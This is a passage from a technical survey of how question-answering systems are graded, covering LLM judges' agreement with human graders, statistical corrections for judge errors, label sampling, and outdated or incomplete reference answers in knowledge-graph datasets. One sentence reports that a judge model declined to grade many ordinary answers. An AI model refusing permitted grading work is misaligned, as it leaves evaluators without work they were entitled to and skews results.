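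GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on human-written solutions, but its winning rate on solutions written by language models was 0. All six judges had lower winning rates on the model-written solutions than on the human-written ones. The results on model-written solutions matter more, because the benchmark's main purpose is to rank language models.

However, neither the pass nor the failure is well established. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 of the solutions, while the test's developers recommend 50 to 100. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate on human-written solutions is 0.15 to 0.95, so it could be a poor substitute or an excellent one. There were only 15 model-written solutions, or about nine per reviewer, so even a good judge would be unlikely to beat any reviewer by a statistically significant margin. The lower correlation on the model-written solutions, 0.64,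 is a better reason for concern than the winning rate of 0.

The original test requires the same people to grade every answer, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of answers and a few human grades for each, then replaces one of those grades with the judge's. The judge passes if the grades with this replacement agree with each other about as well as the all-human grades do. About 100 answers were often enough. Language models passed in about half of the setups, depending mostly on the task. The test would suit a design like BenGER's, in which different reviewers grade different solutions.

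A judge that passes either test is about as good as one more person from the same group. If those people are careless, the tests are easy to pass. Neither test captures the effect of replacing all the graders with one judge. The individual habits of ten graders partly cancel out in a total, but a single judge repeats the same habit on every answer. A judge can therefore pass and still give a total several points too low.

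### Correcting a total for known errors

If the judge's error rates are known, its total can be corrected. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $s$ the strict error rate and $l$ the lenient error rate. The judge accepts a share $1-s$ of the correct answers and a share $l$ of the wrong ones, so the share it accepts overall is

$$p = \theta(1-s) + (1-\theta)\,l.$$

Solving this for $\theta$ gives

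$$\theta = \frac{p - l}{1 - s - l}.$$

In the fire-safety study, the judge accepted 62.1% of the answers. With $s = 0.15$ and $l = 0.032$, the corrected total is (0.621 − 0.032)/0.818 = 72.0%, where the denominator is Youden's J. This is exactly the share that people accepted, and the match is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same answers as the total. The correction becomes useful when people grade a sample and the judge grades everything else.

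Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to correct for imperfect medical tests. They also show that a judge overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below $l/(s+l)$ and understates it when the true accuracy is above that point. For the fire-safety judge, the point is 18%, so it understates the accuracy of almost every system. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the point is 75%. Weak systems then look better than they are and strong ones look worse, so their scores are closer together than their true accuracies. Under the fire-safety judge, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 8.2.

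The corrected total is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge grades $n$ answers, and people label $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers to measure the error rates, the variance of the corrected total is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{l(1-l)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers, which costs little, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on this approach contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw total almost never contained it, except where the two kinds of error cancelled.

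### Error rates that change between systems

The correction is most appealing when it means people have to grade fewer answers. A team could have people grade one system's answers, measure the judge's error rates, and reuse those rates for every later system. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the later systems are much better or worse, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

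The fire-safety judge often rejected answers with more detail than the official one, so it probably rejects a larger share of correct answers from models that tend to give more detail. People graded only GPT-4o's answers, so the judge's error rates on other models' answers are unknown. With all relevant documents in the prompt, the judge gave GPT-4o 59.0% and Exaone 3.5 7.8B, a smaller Korean model, 47.3%. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on GPT-4o's answers gives 68.2% and 53.9%. But if the judge wrongly rejected 30% of Exaone's correct answers instead of 15%, Exaone's corrected score would be 66.0%, only 2.2 points below GPT-4o's.

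Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a judge based on Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased that gap to 33.0 points. The 95% interval ran from 19.4 to 49.3, which made the wrong ranking look statistically certain.

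This happened because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers, with a J of 0.09, than Qwen's, with a J of 0.38. The formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. With the fire-safety judge's J of 0.82, the formula would magnify a mismatch by a factor of only 1.2, so question answering with a good judge is much safer than this example, but still not safe for close comparisons. In mathematics, where the judge's J was similar for both models and the two were practically tied, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

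Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between systems and its confidence interval. This requires some human labels for every system, which removes much of the expected saving. If J is low or clearly differs between systems, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better number.

### Combining human labels with a judge's verdicts

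Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge. It needs labels for a random sample of the answers under evaluation, and it adjusts the result according to how the judge's verdicts on that sample compare with its verdicts on all answers:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

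Here $\bar y_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that people accept, and $\hat p$ is the share that the judge accepts, either in the sample or among all answers. Suppose people accept 70% of a sample, and the judge accepts 61% of that sample and 63% of all answers. The sample was apparently slightly harder than average, so the estimate should be a little above 70%. With the weight $\lambda$ set to 1, it is 72%.

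The original method uses a weight of 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the fire-safety judge, the weight would be about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 71.4% in this example. For a useless judge, it would be close to 0, so the estimate would be close to the average of the human labels. This is a big advantage over the correction formula, which becomes unstable when J is low. In Fiedler's comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 0.9 points behind in mathematics and 14.9 points ahead in biology. Gemma was ahead in biology, but the estimate was about ten points too high, so a bad enough judge can make this method inaccurate too.

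How much does a judge actually save? Suppose that people label 200 answers from a system whose true accuracy is 72%, and that a judge with the fire-safety study's error rates grades so many answers that the sampling error in its own total is negligible. The 95% confidence intervals are then roughly as follows:

| Use of the 200 labels | Interval |
|---|---|
| Average the labels and ignore the judge | ±6.2 points |
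| Estimate error rates and correct the judge's total | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 points |
| Label 100 answers that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected, then weight the results | ±3.7 points |

The correction formula is barely better than ignoring the judge, even though the judge agrees with people 88.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate for the formula to beat the plain average. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a preference task, met their condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier preference task.

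PPI++ does better because it also uses the share of correct answers in the labeled sample, which the correction formula doesn't use. But PPI++ needs new labels for each system, so it makes sense to use it for the systems that matter most in a comparison, and to use the correction formula for a rough estimate when a system has no labels.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference on benchmarks with known answers, using labels for 5% of the data. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, and the intervals contained the true value 89% of the time. Results were similar on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. This is decent for so few labels, but a correlation of 0.77 still leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order.

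### Choosing answers for people to grade

The labels are useful only if the sample represents the answers that the judge will grade. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw answers at random from every system in the comparison. If people grade only the answers that look interesting, or only those from the best system, the measured error rates may not apply to the rest. Graders should not see the judge's verdict or the system's name, because either could influence them.

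The number of labels depends on what they should measure. To estimate an agreement rate $a$ to within $h$ in either direction with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{h^2}$$

answers. For an agreement of 88.3%, this is about 160 answers for a margin of five points and 440 for a margin of three. With 200 answers, the kappa of 0.74 would have a margin of about 0.10.

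Measuring lenient errors takes more labels, since they can occur only on wrong answers. In a sample of 200 from the fire-safety study, about 56 answers would be wrong, and the judge would accept about two of them. Two errors out of 56 are compatible with a lenient error rate from under 1% to about 12%. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the same sample would contain only ten wrong answers. Even if the judge rejected all ten, its lenient error rate could be as high as 26%. Teams with accurate systems therefore need either more labels or extra wrong answers from weaker systems. The extra answers help only if the judge accepts wrong answers from weaker and accurate systems at the same rate.

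Lee and colleagues mention about 200 labels in an example, but that many may not be enough in other cases. Their judge accepts 30% of all answers and also 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is zero, and the confidence interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. If the same judge accepted half of all answers, 200 labels would leave a margin of almost 11 points in either direction.

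Using the judge's verdicts to choose which answers people label can reduce the number of labels needed, as in the last row of the table above. People almost always confirm the fire-safety judge's acceptances, so labeling many of them adds little information. Its rejections are much less certain and should get more than their proportional share of labels. The researcher then has to weight each group by its share of all answers. People accepted 98.6% of the answers that the judge accepted and 28.5% of those that it rejected, so the estimate is 0.621 × 98.6% + 0.379 × 28.5% = 72.0%. Averaging the labels from two equally large groups without weighting would give 64%, about 8 points too low.

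A researcher should decide how to choose the answers people will label, and when to stop, before looking at any labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining human labels with a model's verdicts assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier human verdicts. A team that keeps labeling until its preferred system is ahead breaks this assumption, so it can't use the ordinary confidence intervals. Likewise, a team that rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with people on 200 labeled answers needs new labels to find out how good the final prompt is.

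To find out which of two automatic graders is closer to human judgment, people need to grade only the answers on which the two disagree. When the graders agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those answers don't show which is better. For the comparison between Hit@1 and the judge on WebQSP, people would have to grade at most 133 of the 500 answers, and probably far fewer. This method misses errors that both graders make, so it helps to also grade a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

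## How well LLM judges agree with people and with string matching

Reported agreement between LLM judges and people ranges from almost perfect to barely above chance. It depends partly on which model is the judge, but also heavily on the instructions in the prompt, the quality of the reference answers and the standard the human graders applied.

### What goes into the prompt

A reference-based judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answers, the answer to grade and instructions that define the possible verdicts. A program then converts the verdict into a number. Many current prompts are based on the grading template of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. The template's verdicts are correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model that admits it doesn't know gets a different label from one that gives a wrong answer.

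The instructions have to fit the type of question. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and wrote a separate prompt for each of their three types:

| Type of question | Reference in the prompt | Counts as correct | Counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | That answer | The answer or a clear synonym, with no conflicting answer | Any other answer, or several candidates ("X or Y") |
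| Several correct answers, one is enough | The whole reference set | Every answer given is in the set | At least one answer given is not in the set |
| Ambiguous | None | A request for clarification, or a refusal | A specific answer, even next to a request for clarification |

The second prompt accepts an output exactly when its precision is 1. If the World Series question asked for just one title, "1963" and the complete list would both pass, but "1963 and 1978" would fail. The any-answer hit would accept all three. An extra guess can only hurt under this prompt, so there is no reason to pad a list. The prompt would be a poor choice for the original World Series question because it ignores missing answers.

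One person checked the judge by labeling 50 answers per model for each type of question, following the same rules as the judge. The person and the judge agreed on 98.0% of answers to single-answer questions, 99.3% for multi-answer questions and 100% for ambiguous ones. The study covers five models, but the check probably included only three, because 149 out of 150 answers rounds to 99.3% and no count out of 250 does. With one disagreement in 150 answers, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 4%.

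The 100% agreement is the least informative of the three figures, because a judge that returned "answered" every time would have agreed with the person almost as often. Clarification requests made up at most 3.5% of any model's responses to the ambiguous questions, and three of the five models produced none.

### Early comparisons with people

Researchers started using LLM judges partly because string matching works badly on answers written by language models. Ehsan Kamalloo and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) that exact match and token F1 miss many correct answers from these models. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Cunxiang Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVOUNA, a dataset for testing graders. It contains answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA,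 two large sets of short factual questions. Its labels record whether each answer agrees with the dataset's reference answers.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, chose a task on which people rarely disagree, so that almost any disagreement between an LLM judge and the human graders would be the judge's error. They had nine models answer 400 TriviaQA questions and graded the answers with 11 LLM judges, exact match and containment. Human graders agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

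The main measure was Scott's pi. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement by assuming that both graders accept the same share of answers, the average of their two actual shares. The two measures are usually close, and for the fire-safety judge both are 0.74. In the TriviaQA test, pi was 0.96 for people and 0.87 to 0.88 for the best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. It was 0.66 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller judge, 0.64 for containment and about 0.32 for exact match. Even the best judges sometimes gave a model a total score five points away from the human one.

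Containment still ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, about as high as GPT-4 Turbo's as a judge. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were fairly easy to rank.

The judges caught most wrong answers but missed many vague ones. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong entity, but only 34% of those that were underspecified, such as "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I" in a list of the Tudor monarchs. The human graders had a written rule that such answers are wrong, and the standard judge prompt didn't include it. The missing rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because adding detailed guidelines to the prompt only slightly improved the best judges' agreement with the human graders and reduced the other judges' agreement.

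Some judges also failed much simpler checks. Several sometimes rejected exact copies of a reference answer, and Llama 2 70B accepted many answers that consisted only of a word such as "Yes" or "Sure". Accepting exact matches automatically and sending only the remaining answers to the judge prevents the first kind of error.

Thakur and colleagues also estimated whether the judges' errors were mostly strict or lenient. In their model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$, and otherwise returns "correct" with probability $P_+$ whatever the answer is. This implies

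$$\text{lenient error rate} = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad \text{strict error rate} = (1-P_c)(1-P_+),$$

so $P_c$ is the same as Youden's J. For Llama 3 70B, $P_c$ is 0.87 and $P_+$ is 0.90, which gives a lenient error rate of 12% and a strict error rate of 1%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates are 9% and 4%. The paper concludes that judges tend to accept an answer when in doubt. But it also reports that the best judges made more strict errors than lenient ones, which for Llama 3 70B would require more than 90% of the answers to be correct. The direction of the best judges' errors is therefore less certain than these estimates suggest.

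### Newer judges and longer answers

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested far more judges on longer answers. They had 54 language models grade 1,994 answers, which other models had written with or without retrieved documents. Three trained annotators compared each answer with its reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge scored every answer twice as 0, 2 or 4, with the reference and the answer in a different order each time. The researchers divided these scores by 4 and averaged the two.

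Kappa between two people averaged 0.801. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had an average kappa of 0.813 with people, and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.812. Newer or larger models didn't always agree more closely with people. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.790 and the chat version of GPT-5 only 0.720, while the smallest Llama model was at chance level.

Han and colleagues call 23 of the judges "human-like" and four "super-consistent", depending on how far their kappa is from the average kappa between people. The difference between these groups is too small to matter. GPT-4.5 is in the first group with a kappa of 0.806, while a judge with a kappa of 0.804 is in the second. The more useful finding is that a good judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does. But the people and the judges all compared answers with the same references, so a wrong reference could mislead all of them without lowering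 kappa.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with string matching on reading-comprehension questions, which come with a text that contains the answer. Human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models had a correlation of 0.17 with exact match, 0.36 with token F1 (counting scores of at least 0.5 as correct) and 0.85 with the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B.

String matching did so badly largely because many models answered in full sentences, and exact match mostly measures whether a model answers as briefly as the dataset does. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% with exact match and 84.6% with the judge. The two scorers' rankings of the eight models also differed, with a correlation of only 0.55. Qwen 2 72B was sixth by exact match but second by the judge. Containment ranked models so well on TriviaQA probably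 because it tolerates extra words.

Ho and colleagues started with 200 questions but removed 39 because the reference answer was wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether a judge can compare two answers, but a reference-based judge is most likely to fail on those questions, so the correlation of 0.85 is probably higher than it would be on the full datasets.

### Checking judges against facts

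*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because its annotators judged whether answers were true instead of whether they matched a reference. It covers 998 EVOUNA answers, each to a different question. About half are marked correct in EVOUNA and the rest are marked wrong. Nine graders scored all of them before any labeling began.

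Two annotators then labeled 400 of the answers. They saw only the question and the answer, looked up the facts themselves, and weren't allowed to use language models. Their kappa was 0.74, and a third person settled the 44 disagreements. The 400 answers include all 167 on which FactForm, a new grader from the same paper, disagreed with at least one reference-based judge. The other 233 are a random sample of the rest, and the results are weighted to correct for the uneven selection. Of the 400 answers, 272 were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 gave no real answer or were impossible to judge.

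Some graders return scores between 0 and 1, so the paper defines the two kinds of error using average scores. The lenient error is the average score given to incorrect answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which the scores of correct answers fall short of 1. For a grader that returns only 0 or 1, these are the ordinary error rates. The balanced error is the average of the two, so it is 0.5 for a grader that accepts everything.

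| Grader | Balanced error | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.416 | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.368 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| BEM | 0.274 | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | 0.241 | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| Containment | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.112 | 0.027 | 0.198 |
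| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Exact match rejects 82% of the correct answers. In a pilot where models were prompted for concise answers, it rejected 42%, so answer length probably accounts for much of its error here. Containment does much better because a full sentence can still contain the reference string.

BEM and PEDANTS are older alternatives to LLM judges. BEM is a small language model trained to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent, and PEDANTS is a classifier that needs little compute and is built on the rules of quiz competitions. Both compare the answer with each reference and keep the best score. They reject fewer correct answers than containment but give far too much credit to wrong ones, so their balanced errors are higher than containment's. Containment was the best of the low-compute methods in this test.

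The three LLM judges have only the references to judge by, and most of their errors are strict. By the annotators' standard, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks wrong are factually correct, and about 4% of those it marks correct are wrong. A judge that reproduced EVOUNA's labels perfectly would therefore have a strict error of 0.22, a lenient error of 0.06 and a balanced error of about 0.145. The three LLM judges do better than this, so perfect agreement with reference-based labels can be a worse result than it seems.

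The sampling method makes reference-based judges look stricter than they would be in normal use. True answers that EVOUNA marks wrong make up 22% of the correct answers in the sample. If EVOUNA accepted 75% of a system's answers, this share would be about 10% at the same error rates, and the judges would have fewer chances to make strict errors.

### How FactForm grades an answer

FactForm tries to reduce these strict errors by looking up facts when the references don't show whether an answer is correct. A language model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question alone. A second call turns the retrieved passages into a note of at most six sentences. Neither call includes the answer being judged, so a wrong answer can't influence which facts the search finds. The notes contained the relevant facts for 786 of the 998 questions.

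The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form. A program converts the form into a score:

1. If the output gives no real answer, it gets 0. If it offers several candidates without choosing one, it gets 0.25.
2. If the answer matches a reference or is a more specific version of one, it gets 1, whatever the note contains.
3. Otherwise the note decides. The answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
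4. If the note doesn't settle the question, an answer that is less precise than the reference gets 0.85, and one that gives only some of the requested items gets 0.6. For any other answer, the judge relies on its own knowledge, and the score is 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect.
5. If the answer contains a false statement about the thing the question asks, the program multiplies its score by 0.25.

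The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. This estimate makes up 10% of the final score, mainly to separate answers that followed the same path through the form.

This helps with a question about the largest city in Ohio. The dataset lists Cleveland, which is no longer the largest, so the ordinary judge rejects "Columbus". FactForm finds no match with the references either, but it gives the answer full marks because the note supports Columbus. A loosely worded note can also lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer. When asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale, the reference answer is 8, but FactForm accepted "9" because the note described gales as covering both 8 and 9.

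FactForm's balanced error is 0.035 lower than the best LLM judge's, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050. Feng and colleagues fixed the test procedure before sampling and the analysis code before labeling, which makes this result more convincing. Almost all the improvement comes from answers that EVOUNA marks wrong. When the binary judge received the same note, its balanced error fell from 0.112 to 0.095, about halfway to FactForm's. Adding facts to an ordinary judge's prompt is therefore a simpler way to get much of the benefit.

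FactForm's advantage over reference-based judges also depends on the language model. All the scores in the table come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 and the three reference-based judges had 0.050 to 0.051, on the 285 labeled answers that all four scored. The difference is within the margin of error, and these were the less disputed answers, since Terra had declined to grade many of the others with the ordinary prompts. Still, there is no clear evidence that FactForm is more accurate than a simple judge with Terra. Changing the model also changed FactForm's scores more than the simple judges' scores. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer, though still only a third of a cent.

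### A grader can change a decision

Feng and colleagues developed FactForm after finding that grading errors can lead developers to choose the wrong confidence rule. A confidence rule estimates how likely a model's answer is to be correct, and a system can use this estimate to decide whether to show the answer. One rule uses the model's own probability, and others adjust that probability with a curve fitted to graded answers. Developers usually choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

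Suppose that a correct answer has a confidence of 1.00 under the raw rule and 0.72 under an adjusted one. The squared differences are 0 and 0.08, so the raw rule is better. If exact match marks the answer wrong, they become 1 and 0.52, and the adjusted rule is better. More generally, let $\Delta$ be the Brier score of rule $a$ minus that of rule $b$, let $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ be the two rules' confidences in answer $i$, and let $s_i$ and $Y_i$ be the grader's score and the human label. Then

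$$\Delta_{\text{grader}} - \Delta_{\text{human}} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_i (p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i).$$

An error matters only if the two rules give that answer different confidences, and a strict error always favors the less confident rule. Strict errors therefore add up if the same rule is less confident each time. Exact match made no lenient errors in the pilot to offset its strict ones.

The pilot used 141 answers from two models. Compared with the raw confidence, the rules chosen with exact-match labels improved the Brier score by 0.239 when answers were graded by exact match, but worsened it by 0.103 when people graded them. If a system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, these rules would hide 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones.

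The effect was much weaker in a second experiment with 255 new questions. The rule chosen with exact match was only 0.017 worse by human labels, and the 95% interval included zero. On the EVOUNA answers, exact match and token F1 again led to a clearly worse rule, but containment, BEM, PEDANTS and all the LLM judges led to one within 0.002 of the best. These results give good reason not to tune confidence with exact match, but little reason to prefer FactForm to an ordinary judge.

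### Lists and partial answers

Most of these tests use questions with one correct answer, so high agreement doesn't show that a judge can grade lists. In the study by Ho and colleagues, the correlation between the judge's judgments and people's was 0.77 to 1.00 for names, numbers, places, dates and other strings, but only 0.35 for occupations. A person often has several occupations, and the model's answer can list more or fewer than the reference does.

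In one example, the question was which profession two people shared, and the reference was "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human grader rejected and the judge accepted. In another, the reference listed three professions, and the judge accepted an answer that gave only one. The prompt defined a correct answer as one that matches the reference or is a valid alternative, but did not cover extra or missing items. There were only 72 such answers, from nine questions, so the figure of 0.35 is very rough.

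Thakur and colleagues found fewer problems with lists of the wrong length. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 80% of the answers with too few entities and about 90% of those with too many, but these percentages are consistent with samples of only about ten answers each.

FactForm has the opposite problem from the occupation judge. It gives only 0.25 to an answer that offers several candidates, although human annotators accepted 69% of these answers. They make up 2% of the sample but cause 13% of FactForm's balanced error. Like other prompts written for single answers, FactForm could therefore score the complete World Series list lower than "1963" alone.

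The multi-answer prompt from Goloburda and colleagues, which had 99.3% agreement, gives exact rules for extra and missing answers. ListQA's judge, which grades one element at a time and also has detailed rules, agreed with people on 92.8% of elements. It seems judges can grade lists fairly well if the prompt defines a good list.

### A case of weak agreement

Even a strong model can agree poorly with people when judging answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 test questions for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2. The people gave an average score of 1.240, and GPT-5.4 gave 1.442. GPT-5.4 matched the human consensus on only 18 of the 43 answers, and kappa was 0.144, even with partial credit for scores one point apart.

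The task was harder than grading trivia. Pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.60 on correctness, and with 43 answers any kappa has a wide margin of error. Human disagreement doesn't fully explain the judge's low agreement with the raters, though. On whether the policy documents supported the answers, the raters had a kappa of 0.87 with each other, but the judge's kappa with them was 0.40. The judge received the policy text that the chatbot had retrieved, and may not have seen the reference answers.

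JAMN Bot runs on a compressed version of a small Llama model. The judge's kappa on correctness was 0.463 for the full-precision version. Farinas and colleagues suggest that judges agree better with people when the answers are better, but two versions are too few to establish this.

More worryingly, the judge's scores barely differed between the versions. People rated the full-precision version 0.19 points higher for correctness, but the judge's average for it was only about 0.04 higher. A university that relied on the judge would have concluded that the compressed version was nearly as good.

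### Why some judges look strict and others lenient

The studies disagree about the direction of judges' errors, but they also gave the judges different information and used different human standards.

| Study | What the judge saw besides the question and answer | What people judged | Judge's main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | References | Facts | Strict |
| Chae and colleagues | One official answer | Official answer and legal documents | Strict |
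| Thakur and colleagues | References | Agreement with references | Lenient (estimated) |
| Ho and colleagues, occupations | One reference and the source text | Agreement with the reference | Lenient |
| Farinas and colleagues | Retrieved policy text | Correctness, from 0 to 2 | Lenient |

The choice of human labels can by itself change whether a judge looks lenient or strict. A judge that always knew the facts would make no errors when compared with the fact-based labels from Feng and colleagues. Compared with EVOUNA's own labels, the same judge would look very lenient, because it would appear to accept 30% of the answers labelled wrong and reject 4% of those labelled correct. A judge that followed the references perfectly would agree fully with EVOUNA's labels but look strict when compared with the fact-based ones.

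The size of this difference depends on the type of reference. Checking the references and checking the facts lead to nearly the same verdicts when a question has one stable answer and the dataset lists all its aliases, but not when the list is incomplete or out of date. In FactForm's development data, most strict errors by reference-based judges came from incomplete references.

Answer length also affects whether judges err by being too lenient or too strict. A very short answer is more likely to leave something out, such as the number in "Edward VI", and judges often accept it anyway. A long answer often adds details that the judge can't check against the reference, as in many of the fire-safety judge's strict errors. If the judge also sees the source text, it can confirm that the details are true and may then accept an answer that a person would reject, such as the list of five professions.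 This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways. A fairly easy test would be to have the same judge grade the same answers with and without the source text.

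## Reference answers that are incomplete, outdated or wrong

Hit@1, F1 and reference-based judges all compare a model's answers with the reference answers, so any fault in the references affects the scores. The effect can be large, as in the World Series question, even though every title in its reference set is genuine.

### The Dodgers' missing titles

Stan Kasten was still president of the Dodgers in August 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Dodgers president shuts down talk of sale after Mark Walter's Lakers deal* (2026), so the question still refers to that team. The Dodgers have won nine World Series, in 1955, 1959, 1963, 1965, 1981, 1988, 2020, 2024 and 2025, but the reference set contains only five of these titles. They did not add a tenth in 2026, when the Milwaukee Brewers won, according to MLB.com's *Mighty Brewers prove they're an unbeatable crew, capture first World Series!*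 (2026).

Three of the four missing titles came after Talmor and Berant published CWQ in 2018, when the Dodgers' latest title was from 1988. The fourth, from 1955, is debatable because the team won it in Brooklyn, three years before moving to Los Angeles.

| Output | First-answer Hit@1 | Any-answer hit | F1 with the dataset's five titles | F1 with all nine titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's five titles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
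| All nine titles, oldest first | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| "2020, 2024 and 2025" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Answer-set F1 scores a model whose knowledge ends in 2018 above a fully informed one, and correcting the reference set swaps their scores. First-answer Hit@1 gives the complete list 0 whether it starts with the oldest or the newest title, and even any-answer hit gives 0 to three correct recent titles. A judge following the multi-answer prompt from Goloburda and colleagues would reject the complete list because four of the list's answers are not in the reference set.

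More generally, if a question has $t$ true answers and the dataset lists only $n$ of them, a model that gives exactly the $t$ true answers gets an F1 of $2n/(n+t)$. If the dataset lists half of the true answers, this F1 is 0.67, and a model can score higher only by leaving out true answers.

### An audit of 16 knowledge graph datasets

Faulty references are common in knowledge graph question answering. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets by hand and found that an average of 57% were correct. For WebQSP, 52% of the 100 pairs they checked were correct, and for CWQ, 49.3% of 300. They checked 60 pairs from most of the other datasets. Across the datasets, correctness ranged from 20% for MetaQA (film questions) to 98.7% for FreeBaseQA (trivia questions).

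These estimates are rough. With 100 questions, the true figure for WebQSP could be from about 42% to 62%. It is also not entirely clear what "correct" covers. Zhang and colleagues assessed the questions as well as the answers, and mention poor questions as one reason for WebQSP's low figure. The other 48% may therefore include some vague questions whose reference answers are not false.

They found three types of error in the answers:

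- **Incorrect answers.** WebQSP's answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005, which isn't a place.
- **Outdated answers.** WebQSP's answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- **Incomplete answers.** One question in Dynamic-KGQA, a dataset from 2025, asks for an American actress known for a film "where she also starred as an actor". The only reference is Lindsay Lohan, although Barbra Streisand, Angelina Jolie and many others fit.

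Some questions have no good reference answer. WebQSP includes "What does George Wilson do for a living?", without specifying which George Wilson, and a question about what to do in Atlanta with kids. No metric can score such questions meaningfully, so the only remedy is to remove or rewrite them.

A dataset with correct reference answers may still be a poor test. GPT-4o answered 90.4% of FreeBaseQA questions correctly without access to a graph, even under exact match. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the questions are too easy to test reasoning over a graph.

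Systems can score well on WebQSP even though only 52% of its questions passed the audit. Yuan and colleagues' RouterKGQA has an F1 of 86.4%, so even with full marks on the questions that passed, it would need an average F1 of about 72% on the rest. It probably scores this high because it gives the same outdated and incomplete answers as the dataset. Both draw on Freebase, which has had no updates since 2016 at the latest.

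Scoring against these references is reasonable when every system in a comparison uses only Freebase, because the task is to answer from the graph and the references correctly reflect its contents. But many recent comparisons include language models that answer partly from memory, and such a model loses points for a correct answer that takes the 2020 World Series into account.

### Generating questions from a current graph

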